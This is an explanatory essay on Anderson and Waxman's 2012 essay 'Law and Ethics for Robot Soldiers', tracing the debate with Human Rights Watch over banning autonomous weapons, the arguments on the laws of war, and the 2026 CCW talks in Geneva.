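# Anderson and Waxman's "Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers" (2012)

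## What is the essay, and what was happening when it appeared?

*Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) is an essay of about 6,000 words by two American law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, on weapons that can find and attack targets without a person's order for each shot. They predicted that such weapons would certainly reach the battlefield, but gradually, through small technical steps. Better sensors and computers would make the weapons possible, and armies would want them because of faster fighting and political pressure to protect both soldiers and civilians. Anderson and Waxman advised the United States government to decide early how the existing rules of war apply to these weapons, rather than wait to see how the technology developed. It should then design its own weapons accordingly and explain its standards to other countries as openly as military secrecy allows.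 Otherwise, they warned, international opinion might settle around people who wanted either unrealistic prohibitions or hardly any limits. They opposed seeking a treaty to ban the weapons, arguing that a ban would not work and might rule out machines that spare civilians.

Anderson taught at American University's Washington College of Law and Waxman at Columbia Law School. Waxman had also held senior policy posts in the U.S. government, which the essay advises, at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. Both belonged to a task force on national security and law at the Hoover Institution, a policy research center at Stanford University, and they first presented the essay there. Hoover also published the journal Policy Review, whose readers Anderson and Waxman described as "a general policy audience." They wrote the essay for people who make or follow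 policy, so they kept the legal doctrine short and took the standpoint of the United States and its allies throughout.

In 2012, weapons that could fire without a human decision hardly existed. Nearly one in three US Air Force aircraft flew without a pilot on board, counting many tiny surveillance drones, but a human controller fired every weapon in real time. South Korea had put a sentry robot on its border with the North, but human operators still decided whether it fired. The closest thing to an autonomous weapon was the defensive systems on American warships, which could target incoming missiles automatically while sailors monitored them, because people think too slowly to deal with several fast missiles at once. Commanders were not asking for more autonomy, either. When a reader commented on Anderson's post *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, on the international-law blog Opinio Juris,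 that no officer he had met wanted lethal force without human oversight, Anderson agreed that there was "no appetite for taking the human decision-maker out of the loop completely," but said that small steps might blur whether a human was still in the loop.

### The basic concepts

"The loop" is the chain of steps from spotting a target to firing at it, and one of Anderson and Waxman's examples shows how a person's place in it can change. Peacekeepers are patrolling a city where snipers may ambush them, and small armed robots scout ahead. At first, a robot only looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who is in the loop because they decide whether to shoot. The next model attacks unless the operator, who is perhaps far from the street, vetoes it. The operator is then on the loop. When the enemy learns to jam or hack the radio link, one remedy is to cut the link and let the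 robot act on its own programming, which takes the human out of the loop.

Those three positions describe the human's role, but Anderson and Waxman also distinguished robots by what the machine does. They called a robot automated if it carries out precisely programmed actions in a well-defined, controlled setting, and autonomous if it can generate its own actions to cope with a changing, unpredictable one. A scout robot that fires at any muzzle flash inside a marked stretch of road is automated. If it can detect that a sniper has moved, follow him through a building and choose when to fire, it is getting close to autonomy.

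A weapon's place on one scale doesn't determine its place on the other. The muzzle-flash robot might run with no human in the loop and still be, in the essay's sense, merely automated. This makes the documents of 2012 harder to compare, because the others defined autonomy by the human's role. The Pentagon's definition, as the Federation of American Scientists reported it, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch also included weapons with a human on the loop whose supervision is too limited to matter. Anderson complained on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that much of what the organization wanted to ban "would count as 'highly automated' rather than 'autonomous.'"

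The laws of war are the international rules on how armies may fight. Lawyers also call them international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict. Two of these rules matter most in the essay.

Distinction requires attackers to aim at military targets, not civilians or their property. The scout robot, or whoever controls it, must be able to tell the sniper from a neighbor who has come to the window because of the noise.

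Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are close to it. If the sniper is firing from an occupied apartment building, whoever decides whether to shoot back must weigh the expected harm to residents against the expected military advantage, and must hold fire if the harm would be excessive. Anderson and Waxman admitted that this is a comparison of "apples and oranges." People can agree about extreme cases, but there is no accepted formula for the rest. Anderson and Waxman still held that an autonomous weapon must be programmed to make this calculation, just as a human attacker must make it.

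Both rules deal mainly with how soldiers use a weapon, but sometimes the weapon itself is the problem because nobody could aim it properly or limit its effects. A weapons review is the legal check a state makes for such problems before it adopts a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, codifies the duty to conduct these reviews. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but its military conducts them anyway, and Anderson and Waxman thought it almost certainly regards the duty as binding custom. They also reported, from their own interviews, that American military lawyers had rejected blinding lasers through such reviews.

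Anderson and Waxman described a robot that they thought should be ruled illegal. It would fire only at a person or position that was shooting and that it had positively identified as hostile, but it could not detect nearby civilians. They expected that China, Russia or someone else would probably build and sell such a system before long. American forces might then face a weapon that gave its owner a real advantage but that their own government considered illegal.

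### From the April draft to the December issue

The draft is dated 5 April 2012, and Anderson and Waxman announced it on 26 April on Lawfare, a blog about law and national security. Policy Review did not print footnotes, so with the agreement of its editor, Tod Lindberg, they posted a version with 53 notes for academics on the research repository SSRN.

Several groups and scholars had already proposed treaties by then, and the draft was partly an answer to them. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control had been campaigning for one since at least 2009. In March 2012, according to Article 36's *Killer Robots*, Article 36, a British organization that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Bolton, Nash and Moyes wrote the statement, *Ban autonomous armed robots*, which Anderson and Waxman dated to 5 March, one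 month before their own draft. The three campaigners based their argument on a comparison with landmines. A weapon that goes off when its victim comes near can rarely separate soldiers from civilians, and they saw the same fault, "killing by machine," in a robot that responds to a signal with violence. Anderson and Waxman cited the statement twice in their notes, once for its moral argument and once as an example of a call for a ban, but their main text refers to the campaigners only as "some advocacy groups."

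The larger campaign began seven months later. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch, which has staff in more than 40 countries, released a 50-page report on fully autonomous weapons, produced with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Human Rights Watch (2012) called it the first major publication on the subject by a nongovernmental organization. The two organizations acknowledged that the weapons did not yet exist, but said that some military and robotics experts thought they could arrive within 20 to 30 years. They also said it would be harder to persuade governments to give up the weapons after investing in them.

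Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) mainly argues that a fully autonomous weapon could not obey the laws of war. According to the report, telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter depends on understanding what a person intends, which a robot cannot do, and proportionality also requires human judgment. The report considers technical remedies, including algorithms that would analyze combat situations and a future "strong" artificial intelligence that would imitate human thought, but concludes that the machines would still lack the human qualities the rules demand. It adds that the weapons would probably also violate the Martens Clause, which it reads as forbidding weapons contrary to the "dictates of public conscience."

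Their other arguments would apply even to a robot that could pass a legal test. Soldiers sometimes hold back out of compassion, and a dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to consider that they might refuse. Robots would remove both checks. With their own troops no longer at risk, leaders would also find it easier to start wars, although the organizations called lower military casualties a "laudable goal." The organizations also saw nobody suitable to punish if a robot killed unlawfully. It would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and punishing a robot would make no sense.

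The organizations therefore asked every state to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, both through a binding international treaty and in national law. They also asked states to review technologies and components that could lead to such weapons, from the earliest stage of research, and asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. The ban on development is the most ambitious part, because a treaty that covered only use would not restrict laboratory work.

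Two days later, on 21 November, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, which set up internal rules and reviews for autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced. The proposal to ban the weapons and the government policy for managing them both came out before the issue of *Policy Review* that carried the essay.

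Anderson and Waxman (2012) replied to the Human Rights Watch report on 26 November in a Lawfare post, *Human Rights Watch Report on Killer Robots, and Our Critique*. They called the report an important contribution with useful background on existing systems, but described its conclusions as "overly sweeping and unwise." They disputed its forecast about what machines would be able to do, its moral premises and its faith in a treaty. They also referred readers to "our new Policy Review essay," which the Hoover Institution lists in number 176, dated 1 December 2012, with the subtitle "Autonomous systems and the laws of war."

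The opening of the printed text, which the Lawfare editor Benjamin Wittes reprinted in *Readings* (2012) on 3 December, is almost word for word the same as in the April draft. The changes are small. For example, "will likely but slowly diminish," describing the human role in firing, became "will likely slowly diminish." The opening does not mention Human Rights Watch or the directive.

Tom Malinowski's first reply for Human Rights Watch, which Anderson and Waxman posted on 5 December as *Tom Malinowski Responds on Autonomous Lethal Systems* (2012), addressed both their critique and the printed essay. He used a passage of the essay against them, arguing that if the United States might one day face an effective weapon that it considered illegal to use, it had the classic reason to propose a ban. His second reply, on 6 December, answered a separate critique by Wittes. Wittes published that reply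 with his own response in *Tom Malinowski Responds on Lethal Autonomous Systems* (2012). The debate continued into mid-January, when Wittes posted another contribution in *Tom Malinowski Ups the Game in Lawfare's Discussion of Killer Robots* (2013).

The essay's argument was drafted seven months before the Human Rights Watch report came out, so it was not written as a reply, even though the report, the directive and the issue of Policy Review all appeared within two weeks. The direct reply is the Lawfare post of 26 November. Anderson made much the same point in April 2013 on Opinio Juris, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. He wrote that the essay set out the problem for lay readers and dealt mostly with how the Pentagon should make policy and review weapons. He said a sweeping ban was not its main subject because the Human Rights Watch campaign had not yet begun. He also recalled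 that Policy Review had published the essay "some months" before the report and the directive, which fits the date of the draft but not that of the printed issue. He was announcing a successor, an essay of about 12,000 words for the Hoover Institution, in which he and Waxman revised their arguments and addressed the case for a ban more directly.

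## Why did the authors think gradual automation would defeat a ban?

A treaty banning autonomous weapons would have to define them, and Anderson and Waxman doubted that governments could agree on a definition. They expected armies to hand the decision to fire over to machines gradually, for practical reasons, so no single change would turn a permitted weapon into a forbidden one. They also objected to a treaty for reasons that would apply even if the weapons arrived all at once.

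### How the human role shrinks

Anderson and Waxman first pointed out that better sensors and computers were already taking over parts of flying. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, could take off and land by itself, and automation increasingly let one controller run many drones. Nearly all crashes of the Reaper, an armed drone, had happened during landings under human control, which was a good reason to automate those as well. None of this automation involved firing a weapon, but it made the drones less and less dependent on their operators.

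Demand for automation comes mostly from the need for speed. An uncrewed aircraft can turn harder than a human body can stand, and the side that reacts faster has an advantage, so designers will automate as much of the maneuvering as they can. If two aircraft are moving too fast for people to keep up, their weapons have to work at that speed too. Fighter aircraft also attack ground targets, so automation designed for air combat might spread to those attacks. This last step in the argument is the weakest, because ground targets often move slowly or not at all and are more likely to have civilians near them.

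The other source of demand is political pressure to protect soldiers and civilians. This explains why armies want robots better than it explains why they would want autonomous ones. Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots* (2014) pointed out in a list of replies to critics of a ban. (IHRC is the Harvard clinic that had worked on the 2012 report.)

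The peacekeepers' scout robot shows why an army might go further. Its operator first loses the decision to fire, because waiting for approval takes time, and then the veto, because the enemy can jam the radio link. Each change solves a practical problem, and nobody in the story sets out to build an autonomous weapon. Anderson and Waxman expected armies to phase out human decisions to deal with "some technological or strategic issue unrelated to autonomy." Stealth drones such as the RQ-170 were a real example of how this might begin. They already flew without a constant link and received short bursts of commands that set off pre-programmed routines, because short signals are harder to detect or disrupt.

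Jamming has since had roughly the effect Anderson and Waxman predicted. In the war in Ukraine, where both sides jam radio signals heavily, some attack drones can lock onto a target chosen by a pilot and steer themselves the rest of the way if the link fails. The robot in the essay also picks the target. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported in November that humans still controlled, though very remotely, the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' view that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely rolled out.

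### Where would a treaty draw the line?

Anderson and Waxman therefore concluded that "agreeing on what constitutes a prohibited autonomous weapon will be unattainable." For the same reason, they rejected the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention as models. Governments already agreed on what chemical and biological weapons were, and those treaties mainly have to control ingredients that also have lawful uses, many of them essential to industry. A treaty on autonomous weapons would first have to define the prohibited weapon, and governments would have to revisit that definition as the machines changed.

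A rule can draw a line even when change is gradual. A car at 51 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than a car at 50, but speed limits work because everybody knows where they are. Some legal rules work without a sharp line, including proportionality, which Anderson and Waxman wanted robots to obey. Their own story also contains a clear break, since the first scout robot needs a person's approval to fire and the second doesn't. The Pentagon also defined autonomous weapons in its 2012 directive.

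But human control is much harder to measure than a car's speed, which police can check from the roadside. An operator who must approve each shot, but has two seconds and a screen full of targets, may do nothing except agree. Two drones that look identical may differ in one software setting, which an army could change the day after an inspection. Governments could therefore set a limit in a treaty and still have great trouble finding out who had broken it. This is a better argument than the one about definitions, and it makes gradual automation a serious problem for a treaty, though it doesn't make a treaty impossible.

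Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought a complete ban would be easier to enforce than rules about where and how armies may use the weapons, because observers would know that any use was unlawful. This reasoning works for landmines, which an observer can recognize, but with a drone, somebody would still have to establish that it had selected its own target.

Human Rights Watch had run into the same difficulty in its 2012 report. It wanted the ban to include weapons with only nominal supervision, and Wittes quoted its admission that "Further study will be required to determine where to draw the line." The report also discussed the C-RAM, a defensive system that destroys incoming munitions and gives its operator half a second to overrule it. Governments would disagree about whether this formal veto is a veto in practice.

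In a reply that Anderson and Waxman posted, Tom Malinowski of Human Rights Watch accepted that the technology would probably advance in small steps, but he was sure that the US military and others understood the difference between a human and a machine making life-or-death decisions.

Wittes objected that the ban might prohibit a future version of Iron Dome, Israel's missile defense system. Malinowski answered that Human Rights Watch was not arguing for a ban on systems that fire on unmanned objects such as missiles, and that the debate was about robots deciding to launch attacks that kill people. Wittes welcomed this but correctly pointed out that the recommendation in Human Rights Watch's report contained no such exception, and that the report called these defenses "one step on the road to autonomy." Malinowski's version is still the better proposal, because it is easier to tell whether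 a weapon attacks people or missiles than how autonomous it is.

### Would a ban cost more than it saved?

Anderson and Waxman also objected that a ban might prevent the development of weapons that hit the wrong people less often than soldiers do. Malinowski agreed that robots do not act out of anger, panic or fatigue, and that they can get closer to a target and observe it better because they do not fear for their lives. But he thought a remotely controlled robot could offer these advantages while a person still decided whether to fire, and he asked why anyone would not want that extra check.

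Wittes offered two answers. In the first, humans have already chosen a target, a terrorist leader who keeps women and children around him. A small, quiet robot hovers nearby, calculates distances in a split second, and chooses the moment when its tiny explosion will harm nobody else. In the second, a Hellfire missile steers itself harmlessly into the ground if civilians turn out to be in more danger than the people who launched it had accepted.

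Both of Wittes's examples show well how machines can protect civilians by acting faster than a person could. They are weaker as arguments against every possible ban, because a human selects the target in both cases and the missile's only independent decision is to call off an attack. A treaty that prohibited weapons from selecting human targets could allow both. They are mainly arguments against a broad ban, such as the one in the 2012 report, which also covered development.

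Human Rights Watch and IHRC replied in 2014 that the dangers of autonomous weapons would outweigh any benefits, partly because machines that react faster than humans might escalate a conflict out of control. They appealed to the precautionary principle from environmental law, under which governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious or irreversible harm. They pointed out that nobody had proved that better technology would solve the problems. But nobody had proved that it wouldn't, and if autonomous weapons might spare civilians, banning them is also a risk. The principle doesn't settle which risk to prefer. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also argued on moral grounds that machines should not make decisions to kill even if they make them well, an argument that doesn't depend on forecasts.

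Civilian technology is another obstacle to a ban. According to Anderson and Waxman, the software that decides whether a weapon fires is similar to the software that decides whether an elderly person needs emergency help from a home-care robot. Robotics would spread through cars and homes whatever the Pentagon did, so American restraint would not keep the technology from other armies. In their November 2012 critique, they added that nobody could separate the prohibited parts of a weapon from the rest of the machine during development.

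Malinowski replied that governments had banned blinding lasers even though the technology behind them also has acceptable civilian uses. In the 2014 paper, the ban would cover research only if the technology could serve no purpose other than fully autonomous weapons, or if the researchers explicitly intended it for them. This protects self-driving cars, but it leaves very little of the ban on development, because hardly any software has only one purpose and a government can avoid stating its intentions. Human Rights Watch and IHRC still saw value in forbidding governments to order such weapons openly. The overlap with civilian technology weakens a ban on use much less, since an army that sends out a robot to kill people cannot claim a civilian purpose.

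### Would the important countries obey?

Anderson and Waxman predicted that limits on autonomous weapons would find "wide superficial acceptance among non-fighting states" and have little effect on the rest. Some of America's Asian allies, worried about China, might even want the United States to adopt the technology faster. States that signed would have to fear that others would cheat.

Malinowski saw the prospect of rivals with unlawful weapons as a reason to seek a treaty. He doubted that, without one, Russian and Chinese generals would share information with NATO on how to program robots to respect the law. He also hoped that a ban would keep dictators such as Bashar al-Assad of Syria from acquiring robot armies.

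Anderson and Waxman answered with the example of Assad, who had acquired a huge stock of chemical weapons despite the Chemical Weapons Convention. They thought that if anything kept him from using the weapons against the rebels, it would be the threat of American action. Syria had not joined the convention at the time, so the example shows a treaty failing to restrain an outsider, not a member cheating. Anderson and Waxman also conceded that international law probably helped the United States and others to act against him legitimately. That is a real benefit of a treaty, and Malinowski could have cited it, but it depends on a powerful country being willing to act, so it doesn't help when the powerful country is the one with the weapons.

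Anderson and Waxman thought that when a weapon gives one side a great advantage, others usually adopt it, and a ban may weaken until only rules on the weapon's use remain. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a church council, forbade Christians to use crossbows against each other, though not against infidels, with mixed results at best. Diplomats tried to ban submarines before and after the First World War and failed. A 1930 treaty required submarine crews to bring a ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but this proved unworkable in the Second World War. An 1899 ban on launching projectiles from balloons did not prevent bombing from aircraft.

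Anderson and Waxman also listed bans that had worked. They judged the ban on poison gas very effective, despite the use of gas in the First World War, by Italy in Ethiopia, and by Saddam Hussein against Iran and the Kurds. Governments banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had deployed them, and the United States ratified the ban in 2009. Anderson and Waxman gave much of the credit for the laser ban to military officers who did not want to fight with such a weapon.

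The bans on this list failed because the weapons were too useful to give up. Definitions had little to do with it, since everybody knew what a crossbow or a submarine was. The essay's history therefore supports its prediction about military powers much better than its argument about gradual change.

Whether soldiers want autonomous weapons may also matter. Human Rights Watch and IHRC cited a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 68 percent of those with an opinion opposed the weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel, although a sample of that size cannot have included many of them. Blinding lasers provoked a similar revulsion, but they are a single kind of weapon. Autonomy might improve nearly every weapon an army owns, so an army would lose far more by giving it up.

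The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which opponents had also called impossible, were a more hopeful precedent for the 2014 paper. In 2008, 107 states adopted the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not join it.

### The Geneva talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the UN treaty under which governments banned blinding lasers. Its parties have discussed autonomous weapons since May 2014. There are now 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

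In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and drafted a text. In September 2025, 42 countries said the text was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70.

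The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, so the governments made some progress on definitions. Morales (2026), in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, described a preliminary agreement on what lethal autonomous weapons are, but with weakened controls on them. Governments that share a definition can still disagree about particular machines, and EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?" Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the report left out some of the group's progress but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations.

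The decision fell to the CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. According to Løvold, a clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the week.

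Russia held up the conference on the first day by objecting to the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) described this as a dispute over observers' rights. According to Politico's reporting, as summarized in Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and delegates continued informally to get around its veto. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

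By Thursday evening, Løvold wrote, the draft listed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate," and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol." The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that the talks ran past their deadline on Friday, with Russia among the countries stalling. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text still included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions." Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three. Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

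The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." A group of government experts is to report back in 2028, and the decision leaves open whether the instrument will be binding.

Russia therefore blocked the mandate to negotiate. In his headline, Løvold also blames the United States, which helped weaken the text during the week, but he describes only Russia refusing in the last hours. Stanciuc reported that, according to two EU diplomats who spoke to Politico, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions. Some of these governments may have been glad that Russia vetoed the mandate, because they did not have to do so themselves.

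These disputes were about whether the rules would be binding. None of the accounts describes a deadlock over which weapons count as autonomous. The immediate obstacle was political opposition, which could block negotiations because the conference required consensus. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, says that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, and a majority vote would probably have started negotiations. Governments at the conference never had to agree exactly what to prohibit, so the outcome is weak evidence of whether they could have.

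Løvold concluded that countries serious about binding rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW. They would no longer need Russia's consent, but a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States if they didn't join. It could still affect them if the stigma that Human Rights Watch and IHRC expect from a ban influences governments that never sign it.

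## How did they answer the case against weapons that fire on their own?

Anderson and Waxman addressed four objections to weapons that fire on their own: that machines cannot follow the laws of war, that only a human being may decide to kill, that nobody would be responsible for a machine's crimes, and that war would become too easy. They covered them in about three pages, and some of their best points are in the draft's footnotes.

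### Could a program follow the laws of war?

Anderson and Waxman asked what an army would require of a human soldier doing the same job, and sketched how engineers might program a robot to meet those requirements. For distinction, the engineers could start with a fixed list of lawful targets, such as people who are firing at the robot, and gradually add reasoning that lets the robot recognize targets not on the list. For proportionality, the robot would estimate the civilian harm and the military advantage of an attack, and hold fire if the harm exceeded the advantage by more than a set limit.

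The sketch draws on the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech who designed a program he called an ethical governor. It checks every attack that the rest of the robot's software proposes and blocks those that break a rule. Arkin and his colleagues tried it on a simulated drone. When the drone found enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as protected cultural property. For a convoy between a hospital and an apartment building, it searched for a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings, and allowed a strike that might kill people in a stationary taxi.

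It accepted the risk to the taxi based on a table of five levels of military importance and the civilian harm allowed at each. The designers had made up the values for the demonstration and assumed that the drone could identify what it was looking at. The simulation therefore showed that a computer can apply a limit, but not how to choose one.

The sniper in the occupied apartment building shows why choosing is hard. Suppose, with numbers invented for this example, that four residents are near him and that the robot's shot has a 20 percent chance of killing each of them. The expected harm is 0.8 deaths. The robot rates the advantage of stopping the sniper at 6 points out of 10, but it can't compare the two until somebody decides how many deaths a point is worth. The advantage is worth 0.6 deaths at a rate of 0.1 deaths per point, and 1.2 deaths at a rate of 0.2. If the robot must hold fire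 whenever the expected harm is greater than the advantage, it holds fire at the lower rate and shoots at the higher one, in the same situation. That rule is also a choice, since the law forbids "excessive" harm without defining it as any harm that outweighs the advantage.

Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught at the US Naval War College, opposed a ban. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they proposed that people decide in advance how many civilian deaths an attack on a given target could justify. Armed forces already have a procedure for estimating civilian casualties from a weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings near the target, and Schmitt and Thurnher thought a machine could make this estimate. A human would set the limit before launch, for example by deciding that destroying a tank justifies at most one civilian death. More advanced software might raise the limit for a tank in a large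 formation and lower it for one driving away from the front.

This would work, but the robot would be applying a judgment that somebody made earlier, perhaps about a situation that has since changed, rather than weighing anything itself. Schmitt and Thurnher conceded that the longer a weapon runs after its last human programming, the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their method is therefore least reliable in the changing, unpredictable settings that define autonomy in the essay.

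Distinction can be just as hard. In its report, Human Rights Watch imagined a frightened mother running after her two children and yelling at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand the scene, but a robot might detect two armed people and a third running toward it. Wittes (2012), in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans to Discriminating and Proportionate Robots?*, accepted for the sake of argument that robots would never handle this as well as people, but answered that other kinds of fighting are much simpler. Few civilian submarines look like military ones, so a weapon that hunts enemy submarines would hardly endanger civilians. He also pointed to a factory robot that sorts pills by color faster than any person, and asked whether later machines might tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes in the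 same way. The submarine example is good, but the pill comparison is poor because enemy fighters may disguise themselves as civilians.

The philosopher Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, agreed that robots might reliably identify submarines, aircraft and tanks in a limited area. He expected far more trouble in cities. In many parts of the world men carry weapons as a matter of honor, and a seriously wounded soldier, whom the law protects, may look like one lying in ambush. Sparrow thought a computer would need human-level intelligence to make such distinctions. Computers interpret context much better now than when he wrote, but that does not show how well a weapon would do it through a camera, against people trying to deceive it. The self-steering drones in Ukraine do not show this either, because their pilots choose the targets.

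Anderson and Waxman called the objection a factual one about how technology develops over decades. They said that fully autonomous weapons might never meet the legal standards, but refused to rule out success because such machines might spare civilians. In their 2013 revision, they added that it was a mistake to start with the most difficult environment. Their reply is a good answer to anyone who is sure that robots will always fail, but it gives an army no reason to trust a particular robot.

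A weapon that fails in a difficult environment can still be lawful elsewhere. Schmitt and Thurnher complained that Human Rights Watch had confused unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. A biological weapon is unlawful even against enemy soldiers, whereas a rifle is a lawful weapon that a soldier can use unlawfully, for example by shooting a prisoner. The Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an army must not send a robot that cannot recognize civilians at all into a situation like that of the mother and her children, but it could lawfully use one to attack tanks in a remote desert, provided that something kept the robot from straying out.

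This reasoning also raises a problem for one of Anderson and Waxman's examples, the robot they considered illegal because it cannot detect nearby civilians. By Schmitt and Thurnher's test, the robot would be illegal in itself only if its makers intended it for places where civilians live. In the 2013 revision, Anderson and Waxman put the robot in an "urban, civilian-filled battlefield," which removes most of the problem.

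Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, pointed out that if the weapons could not meet the legal standards, they would already be unlawful without a treaty. Malinowski's reply to Wittes suggests why a treaty might still matter. He expected countries to be able to build effective robots long before they could build lawful ones, and thought the United States would face enormous pressure to follow if its rivals used them. Existing law leaves each government to judge whether its own weapons are lawful, and a government under that pressure would not judge neutrally.

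Malinowski's argument for having a person approve each shot would hold even if machines became very good. Wittes answers it better with his submarine hunter than with his self-aborting missile. In the exchange that Wittes published, Malinowski thought the submarine hunter would work just as well if a human controller had to approve the torpedo. But submarines hide by not communicating, as Sparrow noted, so asking for approval could reveal the weapon.

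Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, offered another possible answer. A faster attack leaves less time for civilians to come near a target after somebody has identified it. Their example was Libya in 2011, where NATO's crewed aircraft reportedly could not act fast enough or stay long enough to hit moving vehicles accurately in a city, so the United States was asked for drones. But people fired the weapons on those drones, so the example supports Malinowski at least as much as it supports Anderson and Waxman.

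Existing law already requires his extra check in some cases. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would harm fewer civilians without lowering the chance of success or seriously endangering its operator. The dispute is therefore about cases where waiting for a person puts the attacker at a military disadvantage, which are the cases where armies want autonomy.

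Sparrow doubted that killing fewer civilians than soldiers do would be enough to justify using robots, even if they eventually managed it. An army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten fighters by pointing out that other armies kill three. He argued that people can demand perfect conduct from soldiers, who are free to behave well even if they seldom do, but that a commander who uses a robot knowing it will break the rules has no such defense. The contrast is less sharp than he made it, because a general who sends tired, frightened soldiers into a city also knows that some of them will probably shoot the wrong people.

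### Must a human being make the decision?

Someone who believes that only a being with a conscience may decide to kill would object even to a robot that never hit the wrong person. Anderson and Waxman found this objection hard to answer because it "stops with a moral principle that one either accepts or does not." They also asked how much automation would violate the principle, which again raises the problem of where to draw the line. In a footnote, they conceded that a person could oppose robot soldiers without believing that machines can never be moral agents.

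Anderson and Waxman gave up on the argument too early, because people can give reasons for a moral principle and others can test those reasons. Sparrow, for example, took his reasons from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that we must treat an enemy as a person even in war. A soldier who asks whether someone is a fighter or a civilian recognizes that this person may have a right not to be attacked. If a robot chooses the target, no human asks that question.

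Sparrow himself saw the difficulty with this. A robot may be only a tool, and an officer who launches a cruise missile at a set of coordinates probably doesn't know whom it will kill either. He therefore turned to social convention. Custom partly determines what counts as mistreating a corpse, yet mutilating one is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. Surveys suggest that many people see killing by robot as disrespectful too, and Sparrow thought this shared feeling was strong enough to support a ban. The argument is a serious one, but it supports a ban today better than a permanent one, because attitudes could change as people get used to the machines.

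A more practical reason to keep people in an army is the danger that robots would never refuse a dictator's orders. This reason doesn't depend on a principle about machines and killing. In the reply that Anderson and Waxman posted, Malinowski called the ability to refuse perhaps the most irreplaceable quality of human soldiers.

Anderson and Waxman answered that the moral code of Assad's commanders would not determine whether he used chemical weapons, and that he did not need sophisticated robots to kill civilians. That may be true of a dictator whose troops obey him, but Malinowski was worried about dictators whose troops might refuse. Schmitt and Thurnher made the better argument that human emotions also produce atrocities, as in Rwanda and the Balkans, so an army without emotions might commit fewer of them. This depends on who controls the programming. Arkin's governor could block an unlawful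 attack, but a dictator would have the two keys needed to change the legal rules stored in it.

### Who would answer for a mistake?

Critics objected that nobody could be held responsible for a robot's crimes. Anderson and Waxman replied that trials after the event are only one of many ways to enforce the laws of war, and that insisting on individual criminal liability could block machines that would reduce harm to civilians. This is a fair point if the machines do reduce harm. But the threat of punishment also gives commanders a reason to find out whether a machine is safe before they use it, so removing that threat could make the machines more dangerous.

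Schmitt and Thurnher thought existing law already held the right people responsible. Anyone who programs a robot to commit war crimes is responsible for them, and an operator who sends a robot that can't recognize civilians into a mixed crowd commits the crime of indiscriminate attack. Superiors who knew of the plan and failed to stop it are also liable. These rules deal well with malice and recklessness, but they don't cover a robot that everyone tested and used with care and that still kills a child for a reason nobody foresaw. Some scholars call this a "responsibility gap." It is small for simple weapons, which do roughly what their users intend, and grows as a machine's behavior becomes harder to predict.

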